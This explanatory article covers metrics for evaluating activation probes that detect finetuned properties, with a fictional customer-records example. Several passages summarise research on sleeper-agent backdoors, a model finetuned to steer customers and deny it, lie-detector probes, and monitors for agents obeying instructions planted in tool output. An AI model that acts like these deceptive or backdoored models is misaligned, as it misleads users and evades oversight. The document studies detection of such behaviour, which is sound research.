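# Evaluation metrics for detecting learned properties in language models with probes

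## What it means for a probe to detect a finetuned property

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a language model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. Researchers began training probes around 2015, at first to find out what a network's internal representations held about grammar and meaning (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Researchers now also use them to check whether a model picked up a particular fact, goal or habit during finetuning. Fitting a probe is easy and always produces a score, but what that score shows depends on the texts used, what the labels describe and what the score is compared with.

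### Finetuning, activations and layers

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then usually finetune it, which means training it further on smaller sets of text chosen for a purpose, such as sample conversations or a company's documents. Finetuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The base model is the model before the finetuning under study, even if it has already been through earlier rounds of finetuning, as any chat model has. A finetuned property is something the model acquired in finetuning and the base model lacks.

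Researchers sometimes finetune a language model to show a specific behaviour so that they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) calls these models "model organisms". For factual knowledge, researchers usually use invented biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives three reasons for this choice. The main one is that, according to earlier work, fairly small models trained on such biographies store and use knowledge much as large language models do. The experimenter can also control the statistics of the data, and no fact can be inferred from another, which separates recall from reasoning. Another advantage is that the base model is unlikely to know anything about invented people.

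A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for that token. This vector is the activation at that layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model common in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt yields 640 activations.

A fact learned in finetuning is stored in the weights, which are the same for every text. It reaches the activations, which the model computes afresh for each text, only if something in the text brings it up, and perhaps only at certain tokens. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people with six attributes each, then fitted nearly linear classifiers to the last layer. When each person had one biography, with the attributes always in the same order, the classifier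 for a person's employer scored about 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. When each person had five biographies with varied wording and order, accuracy was close to 100% before the text had mentioned any attribute. Both models had memorised the facts, but a probe could read the employer from the person's name only in the second. The models learned these facts in pretraining, so the figures may not carry over to finetuning, but the choice of which tokens to probe surely matters there too.

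### The customer records

The running example and its numbers are fictional. A company finetunes a chat model on records of made-up customers. Each record has a name and six fields. A field is a labelled attribute with its own score and test.

| Field | Possible values | The 200 test customers |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Two | 100 women, 100 men |
| Country | Five | 40 customers in each |
| Premium subscription | Yes or no | 20 yes, 180 no |
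| Occupation | Eight | 25 customers in each |
| Year of birth | A number | Varies from customer to customer |
| Has a loan | Yes or no | 100 yes, 100 no |

The test set has 200 customers, each mentioned in five prompts, such as a request to draft a reminder about a phone call. One activation per prompt gives 1,000 activations. No prompt states any of the fields, though a customer's name may hint at sex and country. All 200 customers were in the finetuning data, so the model could learn about them. The probe's training data covers only other customers from the same records.

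The closest published match is an experiment by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They finetuned models on biographies and interviews of invented personas with six attributes: country of origin and favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. In one version, with fantasy names and at most ten possible answers per attribute, they trained a linear probe on 160 personas and tested it on 40 others. Its accuracy was 0.18 for country, 0.20 for music genre and board game, 0.25 for sport, 0.30 for drink and 0.38 for food. Some of that spread may be due to chance because there were only 40 test personas, but an average over the six attributes would have hidden it completely, which is a good reason to score each attribute separately.

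### Making a probe

The procedure has four steps: run labelled texts through the model, store the activations, fit a classifier to some of them, and score it on the rest. For a yes-or-no field such as the loan, the simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p comes out high for training customers with a loan and low for those without. Belinkov points out that the resulting performance depends on the probe, the probing data, the model and the data behind the model. A probe score is therefore never a measurement of the model alone.

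*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) ran texts through the finetuned model and averaged the activations at each layer over the tokens, giving one vector per text per layer. At each layer, it fitted a linear probe and a small neural network using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. It also rescaled the activations with statistics from the training parts only, so that the test texts could not influence the fit.

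Averaging is one way to combine the activations of a text's tokens into one vector. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), every type of probe except the attention probe starts by combining activations in this or a similar way. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

Testing on held-out cases is essential, because a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can separate almost any labelling of a few hundred activations, including a random one. A perfect score on the training customers is therefore no evidence that the probe detects the finetuned property.

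The training and test sets must also contain different customers. Five prompts about one customer give similar activations, so if three are in the training set and two in the test set, the probe can recognise the customer and repeat the label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a similar leak in a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. A random split of the rows put one example from a pair in training and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Splitting by pair gave 0.56. The leak lowered accuracy because the paired examples had opposite labels. Prompts about the same customer share a label, so the same mistake in the customer records would raise accuracy, which is harder to notice.

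### Three claims behind one score

Suppose the country probe predicts the right country for 60% of the test customers, where guessing would be right for 20%. A reader could take this as support for three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the activations carry information about country, that finetuning put the information there, and that the probe would work as a detector on new data.

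A held-out probe score clearly above chance is direct evidence that the activations carry information about a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats showing that a property is decodable from the activations as the proper use of a probe. Determining whether the model ever uses that information when it answers requires an intervention on the activations rather than a better probe.

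The same 60% is weak evidence about finetuning, because names differ between countries and the base model learned this in its original training. In the first version of their dataset, Li and colleagues gave the personas attributes that fitted their names. A model given only the text, with no information about the personas, still predicted the right country 36% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the personas, this fell to 2%. A country probe on the customer records could be using the same hints. The loan field is less exposed to this problem, since the names give no clue to it.

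To attribute a probe's score to finetuning, one has to run the base model on the same texts and check how much of the score the probe already gets there. The texts must match because activations depend on the input as well as the weights, and unfamiliar text produces unfamiliar activations even in an unchanged model. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers handle this when they compare two models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. The researchers first train the autoencoder on the base model with the finetuning data and on the finetuned model with the base data, and then on the finetuned model with the finetuning data. Only features exclusive to that last combination are likely to come from finetuning.

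The 200 test customers are new to the probe, but they come from the same records and appear in the same sort of prompt, whereas real use would bring other wording and topics. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a much harsher test, in which the researchers trained five probe designs on 28 datasets, tested them on a 29th, and repeated this for every dataset. They counted an output above 0.5 as a yes. On several of the left-out datasets all five designs failed badly, and on one, accuracy was below 3%. Accuracy that low means that nearly every text landed on the wrong side of the cut-off, which the paper attributes to a drift in the scale of the scores. Where a left-out dataset contained both kinds of text, the non-linear probes could still rank them reasonably well, so the scores contained useful information even though the detector was useless with the cut-off at 0.5.

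Detectors sometimes work on prompts unlike the examples used to build them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models with a harmful policy that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector was the difference between the average activations for two sets of short exchanges, in which the assistant said yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in those exchanges, yet the detector picked out triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to how far apart triggered and ordinary activations lie in these models. A customer's loan may well affect activations much less.

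### Labels within one model and labels between models

In both the sleeper-agent test and the customer records, the same finetuned model processes the positive and negative examples. The label depends on whether the prompt contains the trigger in the first case and whether the customer has a loan in the second. A probe therefore cannot separate the classes by detecting a trait that the model shows on every input.

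Other properties belong to the whole model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) uses 20 models, each finetuned to hint at its own secret word without saying it, and other models finetuned to assume that the user is a particular gender. Every activation from the model whose secret word is "moon" has the label "moon", so a probe that needs negative examples must get them from other models.

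When a probe is used to detect a finetuned property, the sample size is the number of models. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats each model as one example. The researchers gave every finetuned model the same prompt, joined the last-token activations from every layer into one long vector, and compressed it to 512 numbers. A small neural network then predicted the model's label from those numbers.

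A probe trained on hundreds of activations from each model may learn to recognise the model instead of the property, so the activations should not be treated as separate cases. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, finetuned copies of the model Qwen3-8B on five secret words and trained linear probes to tell which word a copy was hiding, or whether it was the base model. Accuracy was above 98% for every layer and type of prompt they tried, including prompts such as "What is 15 times 27?" that have nothing to do with a secret word. Guessing would give 16.7%. But activations from the same finetuned copies were in both the training and the test folds, so, as the researchers say, the probes may have learned to recognise each copy by some stable signature, whatever its word. They also trained probes on copies from one finetuning protocol and tested them on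 copies from another, and found that what the probes had learned transferred widely. That is better evidence that the word itself matters, although it still rests on five words.

A probe may also detect side effects of finetuning instead of the property itself. *How to train your model organism* presents pairs of models that show the target behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in chat ability because of the training method. A probe that separates finetuned models from base models could therefore be detecting only lost fluency. The remedy is to hold out whole models and to include comparison models that had similar finetuning but lack the property.

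The customer model also has a whole-model property, which is that the company finetuned it on customer records. All 1,000 activations share that label, so no division of the 200 customers can test whether a probe detects it. Such a test would require other models, some finetuned on customer records and some on other data.

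## AUC, accuracy and thresholds for a yes-or-no field

A probe for a yes-or-no field gives every activation a score, and a higher score points towards yes. The customer records have five prompts per customer, so it is simplest to average each customer's five scores and evaluate the 200 averages. AUC and accuracy measure different things, so a probe can do well on one and badly on the other. AUC measures how well the averages rank the customers. Accuracy is the share of customers classified correctly when every average above a chosen threshold counts as a yes.

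### The ROC curve and AUC

At any threshold, recall is the share of positives that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that do. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no score passes, and ends at the top right, where every score does. Scores unrelated to the labels give a curve close to the diagonal. AUC is the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for the diagonal.

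AUC is also a probability. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive and S⁻ the score of a random negative. To compute it from a test set, compare every positive with every negative. A pair counts 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two scores are equal and 0 otherwise. The total is U, the statistic of the Mann-Whitney test, which statisticians use to check whether one group tends to score higher than another. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives,

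AUC = U / (n₊ × n₋)

In a test set of seven customers, the three with a loan have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four without one have scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 12 pairs of one positive and one negative. The 0.9 is higher than all four negative scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than three. U is therefore 10, and AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. For a large test set, it is quicker to rank the scores from lowest to highest, add up the positives' ranks (7 + 5 + 4 = 16 in this example) and subtract n₊(n₊ + 1)/2, which is 6 here. This also gives a U of 10.

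### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all customers classified correctly. Balanced accuracy is the mean of two shares, the positives classified correctly and the negatives classified correctly. Both depend on the threshold, as the same seven customers show:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0/3 | 0/4 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
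| 0.80 | 1/3 | 0/4 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.35 | 3/3 | 1/4 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 3/3 | 4/4 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe gets five of the seven right. At 0.95, it predicts no for everyone, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5, the chance level. AUC is 0.83 in every row because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Raw accuracy is misleading for the premium field. Only 20 of the 200 test customers have a premium subscription, so a rule that always answers no is right 90% of the time. Suppose a probe catches 12 of the 20 subscribers and wrongly flags 18 of the other 180 customers. It gets 174 customers right, or 87%, which is a lower accuracy than the rule's even though the rule ignores the activations. Balanced accuracy ranks the probe higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.5 for the rule. AUC is also unaffected by class proportions, because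 it compares one positive with one negative at a time. A constant answer ties every pair, so its AUC is 0.5.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so they can all change drastically without affecting it if the order stays the same. Dividing the seven scores by ten leaves AUC at 0.83 but puts every score below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 catches nobody. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a milder case, in which a linear probe had an AUC of 1.00 on simple true and false statements but an accuracy of 0.933 at a threshold of 0.5. The probe ranked the statements almost perfectly, so the lower accuracy was due to a badly placed threshold.

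The scores may also be poor estimates of probability. If a loan probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the customers who score near 0.8 have a loan. Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. It groups the scores into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average score and its actual share of positives, giving fuller bins more weight. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four models to recognise correct answers to medical questions. The mean expected calibration error was 0.341, and they consider anything under 0.05 good. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns raw scores into probabilities, cut it to 0.135. AUC does not reflect this improvement because the curve keeps the scores in the same order.

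Log loss does change when the scores are divided by ten. It is the average over customers of −ln p if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no, where p is the probe's score, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. The seven original scores have a log loss of 0.49, compared with 0.68 for giving every customer the same score of 3/7. Dividing the scores by ten raises the log loss to 1.22, much worse than the constant score, although the ranking is unchanged.

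Another gap concerns the low-false-positive end of the ROC curve. A detector that flags one innocent case in three is useless for many purposes, but AUC gives that part of the curve as much weight as any other. Imagine two loan probes:

- With probe A, 60 of the 100 borrowers score above every non-borrower, and the other 40 are mixed in with the non-borrowers at random.
- With probe B, 60 of the 100 non-borrowers score below every borrower, and the other 40 are mixed in with the borrowers at random.

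Probes A and B both have an AUC of 0.8. If each probe's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags five non-borrowers, probe A correctly flags about 62 borrowers and probe B about 12. This is why many studies report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1% or 5%.

AUC alone can give a misleading idea of how much a probe catches at a low false-positive rate. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, finetuned a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the system prompt described an enterprise customer, their probe detected the false denials with an AUC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them at a 2% false-positive rate. When it described a free-tier customer, the AUC of 0.75 seemed to show moderate success, but recall at the same false-positive rate was only 2%, which is what random scores would give. The researchers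 suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free-tier users.

Gao found a similar gap in monitors meant to raise alarms. One monitor, which combined a probe with features of the text, recognised high-stakes requests with an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a threshold intended for 5% false alarms. Part of that shortfall arose because the threshold was stricter than intended, giving an actual false-alarm rate of only 0.7%. A harder task was to predict whether an AI agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool's output. A probe on averaged activations had an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed in at least one of ten attempts. The AUC and the recall count different things here, and 38 cases are few, but the AUC alone would not have revealed that the recall was zero.

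Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate, a compromise between using the whole curve and using one point on it. Dividing it by that rate gives the average recall over the range. For the seven customers, average recall up to a false-positive rate of 1/4 is only 1/3. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal-predicting monitor to maximise partial AUC up to a 10% false-positive rate. Full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Choosing by full AUC would have selected the worse monitor for use at that threshold. The same method failed at 5%, where recall fell from 72% to 57%. Gao had also already seen the test results, so the example shows how the two metrics can disagree but is not enough to recommend the method.

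Precision, the share of flagged customers who are positive, depends on how common positives are, unlike recall and the false-positive rate. The premium probe that catches 12 subscribers and wrongly flags 18 others has a precision of 40%. With the same recall of 60% and false-positive rate of 10% on the loan field, where the classes are equal in size, precision would be 86%. The precision-recall area summarises precision over all thresholds. The usual estimate is the average of the precision at each positive, going down the ranking from the top. For the seven customers this gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.81.

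The chance level of these metrics differs, and for some of them it depends on the field. The table gives the approximate scores that a probe would get without any information about the customer:

| Metric | Loan (100 yes, 100 no) | Premium (20 yes, 180 no) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always answering no | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
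| Precision-recall area | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Log loss, giving everyone the average rate | 0.69 | 0.33 |

A precision-recall area of 0.4 is therefore good for the premium field and bad for the loan field. Lower log loss is better, so its two values are upper limits for a useful probe.

### AUC below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score higher than positives. Reversing the scores turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, but this does not by itself show that the probe works and merely has the wrong sign.

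A useless probe has an AUC below 0.5 about half the time. Its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04 when there are 100 borrowers and 100 non-borrowers, and about 0.07 when there are 20 subscribers and 180 others. Someone who reverses every probe that scores below 0.5 will therefore report an average AUC for useless probes of about 0.53 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. To avoid this bias, the probe's sign must come from the training data, as it does automatically when one fits a logistic probe.

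An AUC far below 0.5 still needs an explanation. The researcher may have swapped the labels, or a random split may have put near-identical texts with opposite labels in the training and test sets. The relation between activations and label may also be reversed in the test texts. If the reversed probe looks promising, the researcher can keep the new sign fixed and test the probe on customers whose data did not inform the decision to reverse it.

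Choosing the threshold on the test data can hide the problem. Aiersilan also tested a method that measures how much a model's internal states vary when it answers the same prompt several times. In one setting it had an AUC of 0.433 and an accuracy of 0.528, so it appears worse than chance by AUC but slightly better than chance by accuracy. The accuracy was measured at the "optimal" threshold, which maximizes recall minus the false-positive rate (Youden's J). On the data used to choose it, that threshold cannot give a balanced accuracy below 0.5, because a threshold that flags nothing gives 0.5.

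### How thresholds move headline results

The clearest example is a lie detector from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), a linear probe trained on activations from a model prompted to be honest or deceptive. They reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the detector in *Did you lie?* (2026) and could only reproduce that figure by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The detector scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of ordinary responses' averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the ordinary responses and used the value that 1% of individual token scores exceed. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

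The correction did not change how the probe ranked the responses, so AUC would not have changed. It is a little surprising that the pooled threshold was too lenient, because single tokens usually vary more than averages, which would make it too strict. It could be too lenient if the highest averages belonged to short responses, which contribute few tokens to the pool. Cooney and colleagues do not explain the error, but they mention that the original researchers had found the threshold unstable, since small changes such as the choice of layer could change recall substantially.

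The customer records could easily produce a similar mismatch. Suppose the company sets the threshold so that 5% of single prompts about non-borrowers exceed it, then flags a customer if any of the five prompts does. If the prompts behave independently, Gao's calculation gives a false-positive rate of 22.6% per customer. Prompts about the same customer are surely not independent, so the real rate would be lower but could still be well above 5%. The company has to set the threshold using the same quantity it will later compare with it, which here is the average over five prompts.

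A threshold computed correctly on one set of texts may fail on others. Mishra and colleagues rewrote the same medical statements in four styles and found the best threshold for each. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial writing, while AUC stayed between 0.68 and 0.81. However, most raw scores were close to 0 or 1, and using the best threshold instead of 0.5 raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

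Other studies found more damage:

- *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look risky.
- In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.996. On closely matched pairs of requests AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, and the old thresholds flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones.
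- *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a threshold set so that 10% of scores on general text would exceed it. The share was 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions.

Resetting the threshold on text like the test data fixes some of this. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* set it on half of the safe XSTest prompts, and about 5% of the other half scored above it. Any score, good or bad, would give a similar match when the two halves come from the same source. The methods differed in recall, which ranged from 6% to 86% at that false-positive rate. In *The Entanglement Wall*, by contrast, an error of 0.23 to 0.33 remained even with thresholds chosen on matched pairs, so the ranking itself had become worse.

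### Whether every method had the same kind of threshold

A comparison between methods is fair only if they all get their thresholds by the same rule. Aiersilan's study of hallucinations used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the probes but the Youden-optimal threshold for each of the other methods, which favours the other methods. The paper does not state which data Aiersilan used to choose the Youden-optimal thresholds. The probes still came out far ahead, with accuracy of at least 0.80 on every dataset, so using the same rule would probably have widened the gap. The AUC comparison, however, favours the probes, because they could use the best of about 30 layers.

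Mishra and colleagues handled thresholds more carefully. They report accuracy at 0.5 and at the Youden-optimal cut-off, and warn that the second figure is an optimistic ceiling because they chose that cut-off on the test set. For textbook prose, mean accuracy over four models was 0.70 at the fixed cut-off and 0.73 at the optimal one. They compare the probe with other methods by AUC only, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect that comparison. However, they report the probe at its best layer on the test set, which gives it an advantage that matters where results are close. On the two larger models, the probe only matched a simple alternative, the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

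Thresholds also complicate the main comparison in Cooney and colleagues. They set three trained detectors to flag 1% of ordinary responses, but they had a language model rate how suspicious each response was from 0 to 10 and counted 8 or more as a lie. A strict threshold can greatly lower balanced accuracy without changing the ranking that AUC measures, and one of the trained detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUC of 0.75. Some of the language model's lead in balanced accuracy may come from its more favorable threshold.

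In their tests on AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the score that 1% of the harmless steps in the test data exceeded. This is a fair way to compare detectors, equivalent to reading one point off each ROC curve. But it gives no evidence that a threshold chosen before seeing the test data would have worked equally well.

### Fixing a threshold in advance

To set the threshold, the company needs a third group of customers, separate from the training and test groups. It runs the finished probe on this calibration group, sets the threshold, and only then scores the test customers. If balanced accuracy is the target, it picks the threshold that maximizes it in the calibration group. Skipping this step can inflate the result, as in the table for the seven customers, where picking the best threshold after seeing the scores raises balanced accuracy from 0.71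 to 0.88.

Setting a threshold for a fixed false-positive rate requires enough calibration customers. Suppose the company sets the threshold at the highest score among m customers whose answer is no. The true false-positive rate is above 5% only if all m customers missed the top 5% of such scores, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power m. Gao uses this to show that the company needs at least 59 negatives for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, and at least 299 for a rate of at most 1%. To get 59 negatives, the company would need about 66 calibration customers for the premium field and about 118 for the loan field.

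With the minimum number of negatives for calibration, the threshold is very strict, which lowers recall. The monitor for high-stakes requests had only 69 negatives, so its threshold for 5% false alarms had to be the highest score among them. The refusal monitor had 372, so its threshold could be the twelfth-highest score. The calculation also assumes that later customers and prompts resemble those in the calibration group. They apparently did not in the test with planted instructions, where thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20%.

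### Which metric to use

AUC measures whether a field is detectable. It needs no threshold, so a badly placed cut-off cannot hide a real signal, and its chance level is 0.5 for every yes-or-no field. Balanced accuracy or recall at a fixed false-positive rate can show whether the detector is usable, provided the threshold is fixed before anyone looks at the test scores. For the loan field, balanced accuracy is reasonable if missing a borrower is about as bad as wrongly flagging someone else. For the premium field, recall at a 5% false-positive rate is more informative, because even that rate means nine wrongly flagged customers in a test set with only 20 subscribers.

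## Fields with many values, rare values or numbers

The yes-or-no metrics cover three of the six customer fields: sex, premium subscription and loan. Country, occupation and year of birth need different metrics with different chance levels, which makes it harder to tell which field a probe detects best.

### Country and occupation

A country probe gives each customer five scores, one per country, and predicts the country with the highest score. Random guessing gets the country right for 20% of customers and the occupation right for 12.5%. With more than two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for each class. Both fields here have classes of equal size, so balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy. When class sizes differ, a probe without information still gets a balanced accuracy of about one divided by the number of classes, according to *Metrics and scoring* in the manual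 for scikit-learn, a Python library.

Accuracy depends only on which value scores highest for each customer, so a constant error in one value's scores can lower it, much as a badly placed threshold can. If every customer's score for France is too high by a large constant, the probe predicts France for all 200 customers and accuracy drops to 20%. The France scores may still rank the French customers above the others, in which case the AUC for France would be high.

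Two common methods extend AUC to several classes. The first, one-against-the-rest AUC, treats each country in turn as a yes-or-no field. For France, the 40 French customers are the positives and the other 160 are the negatives. The result is the mean of the five AUCs.

Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, compare the classes in pairs instead. For France and Japan, their method uses only the 80 customers from those countries. It computes one AUC from the France scores, with the French as positives, and another from the Japan scores, with the Japanese as positives. A(i, j) is the mean of the two for classes i and j. With c classes, the overall measure is

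M = 2 / (c(c − 1)) × the sum of A(i, j) over all pairs

Country has 10 pairs and occupation has 28. M is 0.5 when the scores do not separate the classes at all. Hand and Till recommend estimating the uncertainty of M by bootstrap, recomputing M on many random resamples of the test cases.

With classes of equal size, as in the customer records, both methods give exactly the same number. They differ when some classes are rare. For example, a probe might separate Japanese customers perfectly from everyone else but be unable to tell the French from the Belgians. With 95 French, 95 Japanese and 10 Belgian customers, its M is 0.83 and its one-against-the-rest AUC is 0.90. The second figure is higher because Belgians make up less than a tenth of the negatives for France. *Learning with Multiclass AUC* (2021) proves that one-against-the-rest AUC weights each pair by class size in this way. M is the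 safer choice because a failure on a rare class hardly affects one-against-the-rest AUC.

Both averages can hide uneven results, as *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (2025) points out for M. Suppose a probe recognises every Japanese customer but cannot tell the other four countries apart. It gets all 40 Japanese customers right and guesses among the four countries for the other 160, so its accuracy is 40% and M is 0.70. A second probe that is right about 40% of the customers from each country could have the same two scores. Recall for each country distinguishes them, because the first probe has 100% for Japan and about 25% for each of the others, while the second has 40% for every country.

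### Rare values and macro F1

Many studies with unequal classes report macro F1. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, which can make a useless probe look good. For the premium field, a rule that always answers "no" has a weighted F1 of 0.85 but a macro F1 of 0.47. The earlier premium probe, which identifies 12 of the 20 subscribers, has a weighted F1 of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.70.

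Macro F1 has no fixed chance level. On the country field, random guessing gives about 0.20, but naming the same country every time gives 0.07. The practical solution is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and use its score as the chance level. According to scikit-learn's documentation, some studies compute macro F1 differently, by averaging precision and recall across classes first and then taking their harmonic mean, and the results are not equivalent.

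Giving rare classes equal weight makes the score noisier. If only three test customers were pilots, misclassifying one of them would lower balanced accuracy over the eight occupations by about four percentage points. With 25 customers in every class, one error would lower it by half a point.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes for attributes such as gender and ethnicity, whose classes were very unequal in size. The probes beat random and majority guessing in some later layers on nearly all the datasets, but macro F1 reached only about 0.4. The researchers also trained probes on two classes per attribute, randomly discarding cases from the larger class until both were the same size. This makes the chance level easy to interpret, but it loses data and narrows the question. For ethnicity, the two-class probe could only show whether white and Black participants were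 distinguishable.

### Year of birth

Year of birth needs a metric that treats a small error as better than a large one. Three are useful:

- The concordance index takes every pair of customers born in different years and gives the share in which the probe predicts the later year for the younger customer. Tied predictions count as half. On a yes-or-no field this is exactly AUC, and chance is again 0.5.
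- Spearman's rank correlation is the correlation between the customers' ranks by predicted year and by actual year. Chance is 0.
- R², the share of variance explained, is 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)². Giving everyone the mean year of the test customers scores 0.

For example, a probe might predict birth years of 1960, 1955, 1970, 1985 and 1980 for five customers born in 1950, 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990, respectively. It puts 8 of the 10 pairs of customers in the right order, so the concordance index is 0.8. The rank correlation is also 0.8, but its chance level is 0, compared with 0.5 for the concordance index. R² is 0.75.

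If every prediction were 20 years later, the concordance index and rank correlation would not change, but R² would fall to −1.25. A negative R² on held-out data means that the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean. It is common for a probe that has fitted noise, and it does not show that the relation is reversed. scikit-learn's "explained variance" score ignores constant errors and would stay at 0.75 here, so researchers should state which of the two scores they report.

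R² also depends on how much the birth years vary. A typical error of ten years gives an R² of 0.75 if their standard deviation is 20 years, but 0.31 if it is 12. The mean absolute error is easier to interpret because it is in years, and it is worth reporting as well.

Pearson's correlation, another common choice, is unaffected by errors in offset or scale. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) used it to score probes that predict, from activations on innocuous prompts, a model's answers to questions it normally refuses. For one model, most correlations were around 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.49, even if the predictions are shifted and rescaled to fit as well as possible.

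If birth years are divided into decades and treated as classes, a prediction of 1979 for someone born in 1980 counts as fully wrong. Treating ordered values as classes can also change which model scores higher. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) labelled 636 sentences with a score from −5 to 5 and with one of seven ordered tiers, then trained linear probes for both on five models. The language model Qwen2.5-3B had a higher R² on the score than the sentence-embedding model MPNet (0.78 compared with 0.74), but a much lower weighted F1 on the tiers (0.57 compared with 0.71). In the confusion matrices, most errors were between neighbouring tiers, and F1 penalises those as heavily as any other.

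### Comparing one field with another

An accuracy of 40% is twice the chance level for country and more than three times the chance level for occupation. A common way to put them on one scale is

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe. It gives 0.25 for country and 0.31 for occupation. A loan probe would need an accuracy of 62.5% to reach 0.25. If a probe is right about a share s of the customers and guesses at random for the others, its rescaled accuracy is s. The same formula turns AUC into 2 × AUC − 1.

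Subtracting chance accuracy without dividing by the largest possible gain over chance can change how fields rank. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports accuracy of 0.940 for a probe that predicts a persona's role and 0.884 for one that predicts the medium of a text. With shuffled labels, the probes scored 0.575 and 0.504. The gain over shuffled labels is slightly larger for medium (0.380 compared with 0.365), but rescaled accuracy is higher for role (0.86 compared with 0.77) because the role probe had less room to improve on its chance level.

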